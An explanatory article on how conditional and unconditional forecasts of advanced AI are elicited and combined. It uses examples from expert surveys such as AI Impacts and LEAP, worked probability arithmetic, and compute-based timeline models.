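# Conditional and unconditional forecasts of advanced AI: how they are elicited and what each is worth

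## What is the difference between a conditional and an unconditional forecast?

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives a probability, date or quantity for something that AI may do or bring about. An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that could affect the outcome, including the chance of wars, new laws and slowdowns. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event happens. "How likely is human-level AI by 2040?" is an unconditional question, and adding "if governments cap the computing power that companies may use" makes it conditional. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting such forecasts from people by a set procedure.

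Most of the forecasts discussed here are either timelines or risk estimates. A timeline gives the date by which AI reaches some level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Each study has its own definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it fairly strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panelists will agree that such a system exists. A risk estimate gives the probability of some harm. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave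 a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Both figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys every month.

Studies differ in whom they ask. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Karger and colleagues wanted economic forecasts, so their final sample had 69 economists, along with 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

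A good record on geopolitics may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a short period for judging people who also forecast dates in the 2050s.

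### The law of total probability

Write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", for its probability on the supposition that B happens. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

In words: throw out every future in which B fails, then ask what share of the remaining probability belongs to futures in which A comes true. The law of total probability ties conditional and unconditional forecasts together:

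P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

An unconditional forecast is an average of conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition. The conditions might be slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, for example. There can be any number of them, as long as they don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

Let A be "AGI by 2035" and let B be "compute growth continues", where compute is the computing power that goes into developing and running AI. Forecaster 1 gives B a 60% chance, and puts AGI by 2035 at 50% if compute keeps growing and 20% if it doesn't:

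0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38.

Forecaster 2 also says 38%, but gives that answer whether or not compute grows. If chip production stalled in 2028 and compute growth stopped, Forecaster 1 should drop to 20%, while Forecaster 2 would have no reason to move. If growth clearly continued, Forecaster 1 should rise to 50%. The two disagree about what to expect on learning of a compute slowdown, which need not be the same as what the slowdown would cause. Anyone who asked only for the headline number would miss this disagreement.

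Two forecasters can also give different unconditional forecasts of AGI while agreeing on the conditional ones. Suppose Forecaster 3 shares both of Forecaster 1's conditional answers but thinks compute growth is 90% likely. Forecaster 3's unconditional forecast is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 47%. These two disagree only about how likely compute growth is, so better evidence about chip supply might resolve their disagreement, but it would not resolve the one between Forecasters 1 and 2.

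Metaculus' *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs*, an announcement from an online forecasting platform, describes a question format that can reveal such differences by asking for the chance of one event if another happens, and again if it doesn't. In the platform's example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. Metaculus points out that two people could give identical separate forecasts for Bing and Alphabet and still have quite different views of how the two are related.

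### Kinds of condition

Five kinds of condition turn up in AI forecasting.

- A standing assumption applies to every answer in a study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".
- A driver is a factor that pushes AI progress or risk up or down, such as compute, investment or regulation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate that, on OpenAI's own projection of its compute, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.
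- A capability result is something that an AI system turns out to be able to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people differ most over one such question: given AI that is superhuman at AI research, does AI that beats top experts at everything soon follow?
- A scenario is a description of a whole state of the world. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, one that kills over 10% of the people alive within five years, at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.
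- A policy is a deliberate act, usually by a government. Karger and colleagues asked how each of six proposals would change economic growth and the share of people in the labor force, both overall and in a world of rapid AI progress.

The boundaries are loose. Regulation can be a driver in one study and a policy in the next, and people can condition a mathematical model on a measurement much as they would ask a person to forecast under a supposition. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues conditioned their model by keeping only the runs in which AI was by then speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, their interpretation of an estimate by the evaluation group METR. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later, because the extra condition implied slower growth than most of the remaining runs had shown.

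### The conditions nobody states

An unconditional forecast is supposed to account for every possible future. Molly Hickman, a forecaster who then worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, explains in the essay *Forecasting* why no actual forecast does. To forecast some bad outcome U by 2100, Hickman tries to imagine the possible worlds of 2100, estimates the chance of U in each, and combines these estimates according to how likely each world seems. This is the law of total probability with worlds as the conditions. (The essay describes the last step both as finding the median world and as finding the center of mass, but the law requires the center of mass.) Nobody can imagine all the worlds, so Hickman sorts them into a few types. The final probability depends on that sorting and on the guess that it leaves out nothing important.

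Hickman suspects that some people consider only the most likely world and report the chance of U in that world. This can cause a large error. Suppose the most likely world has a 50% chance of occurring and a 2% risk of U, a second world has a 30% chance and a 10% risk, and a third has a 20% chance and a 40% risk. The overall risk of U is 1% + 3% + 8% = 12%. Someone who considers only the most likely world will answer 2%, giving a conditional forecast without realizing it.

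Stated conditions also imply unstated ones. When the institute's studies asked participants to suppose that a certain policy was in force by a certain year, participants sensibly asked themselves what kind of world would adopt it. If the policy seems out of the question in the most likely world, the forecaster has to imagine a stranger one. Hickman's deliberately silly example includes dragons and a nuclear attack on Britain. A model's assumptions are also conditions. The seven-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculate is conditional both on a compute slowdown and on their model's assumption that there is no software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI improves AI through better algorithms without needing more hardware.

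People also drop the condition when they repeat a forecast. The headline from LEAP's timelines survey is that experts expect AGI by 2050 (superforecasters say 2047). That date is the experts' median answer assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts' median chance of arrival by 2065 was 75%. Someone who held these views would give AGI an unconditional chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. Their unconditional chance would therefore reach 50% sometime between those years. Likewise, any chance Lifland and colleagues give to a deliberate slowdown, which they call for in the same post, should make their unconditional forecast for 2027 lower than the published one.

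Asking openly about some of a forecast's hidden conditions may be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, argues that a decisionmaker can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a given course of action would change that number. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025), which writes up joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, argues that conditional questions help experts find out what they think. For example, an expert who starts with 10% for U might then estimate a 20% chance of a related event O, a 45% chance of U if O happens, and a 5% chance of U if it doesn't. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance of U. Researchers can also use conditional answers to calculate a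 question's value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects its answer to move another forecast.

Hickman also raises the main objection. The answer to a conditional question about a policy mixes the policy's effect with what its adoption would reveal about the world. Telling forecasters to hold all else equal makes their forecasts impossible to score, because a world in which only the policy changes will never exist.

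### Why group medians need not add up

Surveys seldom publish individual answers. They publish medians, and medians don't obey the law of total probability even when every respondent does. Take three forecasters whose answers are each perfectly consistent:

| | Chance of B | Chance of A if B | Chance of A if not B | Overall chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
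| Forecaster Y | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Forecaster Z | 90% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% | 19% |

Applying the law of total probability to the first three medians gives 30%, but the median overall forecast is 19%. This gap doesn't mean that any forecaster made a mistake. Forecaster Y gave the middle answer in the first two columns and Forecaster Z gave it in the last, so the bottom row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.

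Averages are more consistent, though not for conditional forecasts. If each forecaster states the chance of "A and B" and the chance of "A without B", the averages of the two sum to the average chance of A. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this the marginalization property, meaning that pooling opinions and then computing the chance of an event gives the same result as computing first and pooling afterwards. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), a study of how to combine people's probabilities, credits Norman Dalkey with observing that averaging and conditioning give different results depending on which comes first. In the table, the average of the three answers for "A if B" is about 53%, but dividing the average chance of "A and B" by the average chance of B gives about 35%. The second figure is lower because the forecasters who think B more likely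 tend to give lower answers for "A if B".

Even when one person makes all the forecasts, their overall median for a date or growth rate need not equal the weighted average of their conditional medians. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will come in 2030 if compute keeps growing and in 2060 if it doesn't, and gives continued growth a 60% chance. Their overall median is 2030, but the weighted average of the two dates is 2042. Consistency requires only that the overall median lie between the earliest and latest conditional medians.

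Karger and colleagues therefore checked each respondent's answers individually, testing whether the scenario probabilities summed to one and whether the conditional forecasts were consistent with the unconditional one. They invited respondents to revise answers that failed either check. They then took the median for each question separately, so the scenario medians may not combine to give the unconditional medians, even when the data contain no errors.

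When comparing answers to two questions, it is safer to compare each person's own answers first and then pool the results. The Forecasting Research Institute did this to estimate what share of all catastrophic risk this century would come from AI, assuming rapid progress. It divided each respondent's AI risk by the same respondent's total risk and took the median of the results, 67%. Dividing the median AI risk, 10%, by the median total risk, 15%, happens to give the same figure.

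## What do the big surveys of AI experts assume?

The most quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys that told respondents to disregard some possible futures. Much of the wording comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The 170 who replied estimated the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. HLMI meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

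Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2040 date therefore doesn't account for the chance of a nuclear war that destroys the world's laboratories. It is less clear whether a worldwide ban on training large AI models would count as a disruption, and respondents had to decide that for themselves. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had used a similar assumption in a smaller survey in 2011. They asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and the median answer was 2050.

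The 2075 date is also conditional on respondents having given a year, because Müller and Bostrom left out of their medians anyone who ticked "never" instead. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", meaning that they never expected to be 90% sure of HLMI. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median from the middle of the dated answers to about their 60th percentile. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date, so its median of 2040 would hardly change.

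For the questions about consequences, respondents instead had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Someone who shared that view but thought HLMI only 80% likely ever to exist would put the overall chance of a bad outcome from HLMI at about 25%. The average depends heavily on who answered. People from the AGI conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a 24% chance, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors. About two-thirds of responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organize.

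### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The research group AI Impacts modeled the main question of its 2016 survey on Müller and Bostrom's, and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. The question kept the assumption about science but made HLMI much harder to reach by requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a law against using such machines, or customers who prefer human workers, should not affect the answers.

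For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part. Random subsets received different questions. To get a date for HLMI, Grace and colleagues took three pairs of years and probabilities from each of 1,714 respondents, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from the average curve, it isn't strictly the median researcher's answer, though Sarma and colleagues and others describe it that way. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

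Nobody asked these researchers how likely a major disruption to science is, so their conditional date can't be turned into an unconditional one. Someone who accepts the conditional 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then, should put the overall chance at 40%. With a 5% chance of disruption, the overall chance would be 47.5%. Readers may not learn that the date is conditional. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* mentions the condition in the article but not in the headline.

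Changing the wording made far more difference than any of this. Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the average curve doesn't reach 50% until 2116. In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

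The researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks came with the assumption about science. Another is that before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in the paper's preprint that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite the instruction.

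The assumption about science can't plausibly explain the whole gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and reports the raw answers from respondents who were asked for the chance within a fixed number of years. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. If the two wordings describe the same event and differ only in the assumption, the chance without the assumption must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of no major disruption to science. For the result to be as low as 2%, the chance of no disruption can be at most 2/30, or about 7%, so respondents would have to think a disruption at least 93% likely. Using averages (34.7% and 12.3%) instead of medians still requires about 65%. Some respondents may be that pessimistic about science, but it seems likelier that going through particular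 jobs brought obstacles to mind that "every task" didn't.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Among people who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the combined forecast was 17 years away, while among those who gave probabilities for set years, the combined forecast reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted both groups equally because they didn't know which way of asking is more accurate.

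Adamczewski found that reports quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, and thinks the two questions deserve equal weight. Combining them, and taking medians instead of averages, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions corrects for selective quotation, but the assumption about science applies to only one of them, so 2073 is neither a conditional date nor an unconditional one. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence in the switch to medians.

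### The extinction questions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked one random group of researchers for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that people's *inability to control* future advanced AI will cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome.

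AI Impacts offered two explanations. The difference might be chance, because the groups were small and had different people in them. Or it might come from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more probable when its description matches the picture they have in mind. The 2023 survey repeated both questions with much larger groups and added one with a time limit.

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents in 2022 | Median and average | Respondents in 2023 | Median and average |
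|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5%, 15.7% | 1,321 | 5%, 16.2% |
| Inability to control future advanced AI | 162 | 10%, 20.5% | 661 | 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5%, 14.4% |

The medians were the same again. The 2023 averages for the general question and the control question differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably raises people's answers, but by less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and about 51% of those who got the control question said 10% or more, only just enough to put the median there.

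Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question that, unlike these three, told them to assume that HLMI will exist. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If anything, assuming HLMI should raise the estimated risk, but in 2023 the average for an extremely bad outcome was only 9%, against 16% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, because AI that falls short of HLMI could also cause a catastrophe. A more likely reason for the gap is that dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for the worst one. Multiplying the 9% by a probability of HLMI would widen the gap further.

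Wording has had much larger effects on other groups. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the experiment is still a reason not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

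Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, gives what seems a good answer on extinction to the common suspicion that worried researchers were keener to take part. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. The invitation also didn't mention risk. The bias that Grace did find would tend to make the forecast dates too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner and were less likely than average to respond.

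AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog listed none as of January 2026, and in April Sarma and colleagues were still relying on the 2023 figures. The 2023 answers date from October of that year, and that survey showed how far opinion can move in a year.

### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, has more recent answers. Its organizers choose experts whom policymakers might consult, rather than writing to everyone who has published. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), these experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from non-governmental organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly,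 it can separate changes of mind from changes in who responds.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year they expected this, assuming it happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute asked for the probability of the condition, so its conditional probabilities can be made unconditional by multiplying them by 80%.

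| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives a date of about 2057.

This treats the medians as if one person held them all, which may be badly wrong. A panelist who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 has no 50% date this century, whatever year they wrote in the second step. As with AI's share of catastrophic risk, combining each panelist's own answers before taking the median would be safer.

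The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047, the same year as in the AI Impacts survey. But their answers imply a 40% chance by 2047 with wars and laws taken into account, whereas the AI Impacts figure is 50% if nothing seriously disrupts science. Also, LEAP's AGI has to be on sale but needn't do physical work, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible but must be able to do physical tasks as well. A country that banned the sale of such systems could therefore delay LEAP's AGI without delaying HLMI.

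### Votes reported as probabilities

LEAP's organizers had trouble with an earlier question that also relied on the panel's later judgment. In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, they described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. That November, the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

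Critics objected that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panelist sees a 60% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that only 10% will. This panelist should expect a share of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Another panelist is certain that AI will end up near the border between moderate and rapid, and that 58% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both write 58%, but the first panelist sees a 60% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 100% chance.

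The two quantities are equal if everyone will agree on which scenario came true and each panelist reports the average share they expect. But even if everyone will agree, panelists could interpret the instructions differently. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI might enter 51%, the average share they expect, or 100%, the most likely share.

The institute first defended its choice by arguing that nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, and that having the panel judge it later lets the organizers settle the question and reward good forecasts. By early December 2025 it had nevertheless corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters for conditional forecasts because the law of total probability weights them by the probability of each scenario, and an expected share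 of votes can't replace that probability. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree.

The critics also complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and panelists had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so a world with less progress would count as slow, and that other people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. This seems a reasonable defense of the voting question. It helps less with forecasts that assume slow progress, since one panelist may be picturing the scenario as written and another a world in which AI hardly improves after 2025.

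### What to print beside the headline number

The condition belongs in the same sentence as the date. LEAP's result could be reported this way: "Taken together, the experts' median answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100." The 2023 survey needs two sentences: "If nothing seriously disrupts science, AI researchers on average give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation, without that assumption, they give 2116." Leaving out the second date would hide how much the answer depends on the wording of the question.

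Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of a single year, along with the spread of opinion. In the combined analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and a median alone does not show this range. The recommended summary still leaves out the assumption about science. A survey that lets people answer "never" should also report how many did and whether the median includes them.

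AI Impacts didn't ask respondents how likely a major disruption to science is, so better reporting of the results can't supply that probability. Its next survey could ask how likely such a disruption is before 2050 and what would count as one. If respondents also gave their chance of HLMI in the event of a disruption, AI Impacts could publish an unconditional forecast next to the conditional one.

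## How do timelines change with compute, investment and regulation?

Surveys that ask for one date reveal little about how much that date depends on money, chips and researchers. AI Impacts' 2022 survey came closest to asking about this, but its questions were about the past. Random subsets of respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made with smaller inputs. The 738 respondents, 17% of those invited, had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences.

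| Imagined change to the past decade | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

(The hardware question covered however many years the 20-fold fall had taken, rather than a decade.)

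Respondents estimated how smaller inputs would have changed past progress, but nobody asked them how smaller inputs would change the date of human-level AI. Turning their answers into a forecast requires assuming that future progress will depend on each input as past progress did. If half the funding means 35% less progress, then 20 years' worth of progress would take 20 / 0.65, or about 31 years. With half the researcher effort, it would take about 27 years. The assumption looks weakest for researcher effort, because in 2022 that meant work by people, and AI now does part of it.

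Hardware seems to matter most in the table, but the hardware question involved a bigger change than the funding question. If costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, hardware would be four times as expensive as it really became, whereas the funding question involved only a halving of the budget. If each doubling of hardware prices removes the same share of the remaining progress, two doublings that together remove 60% would remove about 37% each, almost the same as halving the funding.

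The losses also add up to 220%, so respondents can't have treated the inputs as separate. Funding pays for researchers and hardware, and cheaper hardware lets researchers run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Someone who imagined expensive hardware but the same algorithms would estimate a smaller loss than someone who assumed worse algorithms too. The survey set no unit for "progress in AI capabilities", so "60% less" could mean different things to different people.

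### What LEAP asked about the future

In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the survey mentions the question but not the answers. Even a full ranking of the factors would give only part of a conditional forecast. If most experts named a chip shortage as the main obstacle, readers still wouldn't know whether a shortage would lower the chance of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 35% or to 5%.

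LEAP has forecast the probability of regulation itself. In its next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited EU AI Act powers due to take effect in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

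On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the institute's criterion because Anthropic had already released both models. The criterion also covers only release to the public. A company that can't release a model may still use it for research, so a restriction could leave the pace of AI development almost unchanged. It could still delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition requires the system to be on sale. To estimate the delay, the institute would have to ask for the date of AGI twice, once assuming a restriction by 2030 and once assuming none.

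### Matthew Barnett's two dates

Unlike the surveys, Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay on transformative AI gives both a conditional and an unconditional date. The essay covers AI with effects as large as raising world output 30% above its previous peak within a year. Barnett thought such AI would probably arrive within about 15 years, assuming no substantial delays and no large disasters such as war. Barnett's median was 20 to 30 years away after taking everything into account, including the substantial regulation Barnett expected.

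The difference of 5 to 15 years reflects both the effect of regulation and war and the chance that Barnett's model was wrong, because the later date allows for all of these. Barnett later added a full probability curve for the case with no such delays and no global depression, reasoning that it might better show how close the technology was.

Readers can check conditional and unconditional forecasts against each other, as a commenter did with Barnett's essay. The essay originally gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. The commenter compared this with an older model of AI progress that gave about 28%, and Barnett replied that the model's forecast assumed no coordinated delays, regulation or war. The commenter answered that those conditions couldn't explain such a large gap, because the chance of no significant delay before 2030 was surely at least 20%. By the law of total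 probability, someone who accepted the model's 28% would have to put the overall chance at no less than 0.2 × 28%, or 5.6%. Barnett conceded that 3% to 6% would have been more reasonable, and raised the published figure to 5% and later to 18%, partly because the tool used to draw the curve had distorted it.

### From compute growth to time horizons

A forecaster can model how progress depends on an input and calculate what happens when the input changes, instead of asking people. Whitfill and colleagues did this for compute. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured in human working time. METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

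In this derivation, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and E is the compute used for research experiments. A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, so effective compute is A × C. The yearly growth rate of any of these quantities is written g( ), with the quantity in the parentheses. The derivation has four steps.

1. Assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

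   g(Y) = s × [g(C) + g(A)],

   where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

2. Assume that experiments are what improve algorithms, and that improvements may get harder to find as algorithms get better. Economists often write this as

   g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β,

   where λ and β are positive constants. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). If algorithms get ahead of this pace, the fraction shrinks and they slow down, and if they fall behind, they speed up. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any such gap closes within months.

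3. Assume that companies keep dividing their research and development (R&D) compute, R, between training and experiments in the same proportions. Training compute and experimental compute then both grow at the rate g(R), which gives

   g(Y) = s × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

4. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is also constant, s must be too. The whole multiplier is then a fixed number c, and

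   g(Y) = c × g(R).

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Step 2 assumes no software-only singularity by leaving out research labor. In that step, a company's algorithms improve only as fast as its experimental compute allows, however many AI researchers it runs. If AI labor could replace experiments, progress might speed up even if compute stayed constant, and the result would no longer hold.

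Whitfill and colleagues based future investment on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows in about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, as mentioned earlier.

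A slowdown delays later milestones more than earlier ones, because more of the progress towards them has to happen at the slower pace. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend comes one year late, but one due at the start of 2032 comes four years late. Milestones with harder tasks or higher success rates are due later, so the slowdown delays them more.

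The theory implies that, with algorithms held fixed, equal percentage increases in training compute should bring equal percentage increases in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. If returns do diminish, AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

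This check supports step 1 but doesn't test step 2, on which much of the conclusion depends. Compute grew at one steady rate throughout the period, so we can't tell from the record how algorithmic progress would change if compute grew at a different rate. If a growing supply of talented researchers had been driving algorithmic progress, the two trends might have looked the same. Whitfill and colleagues do consider a version in which human researchers matter as well as experiments. If hiring continues at OpenAI's recent rate, halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% rather than 50%. Including human labor therefore makes little difference here, but this version has no term for AI labor that multiplies as AI improves.

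Newer data also cast doubt on step 4. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that time horizons were by then doubling every four to four and a half months. Unless compute growth had sped up by a similar factor, something else was contributing to the faster doubling.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model includes a feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues leave out, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead.

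The group first estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model then tracks the inputs to research over time: computing power, human labor and the AI systems that assist it. More research raises effective compute, which brings better AI, which speeds up research. Shortages of chips or investment slow this progress, while automation accelerates it. Nobody knows the right values for the model's settings, so the group runs it many times with different plausible ones, and the spread of dates across the runs is the forecast.

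After the Automated Coder, the main obstacle is research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher when it also matches the best human at research taste. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

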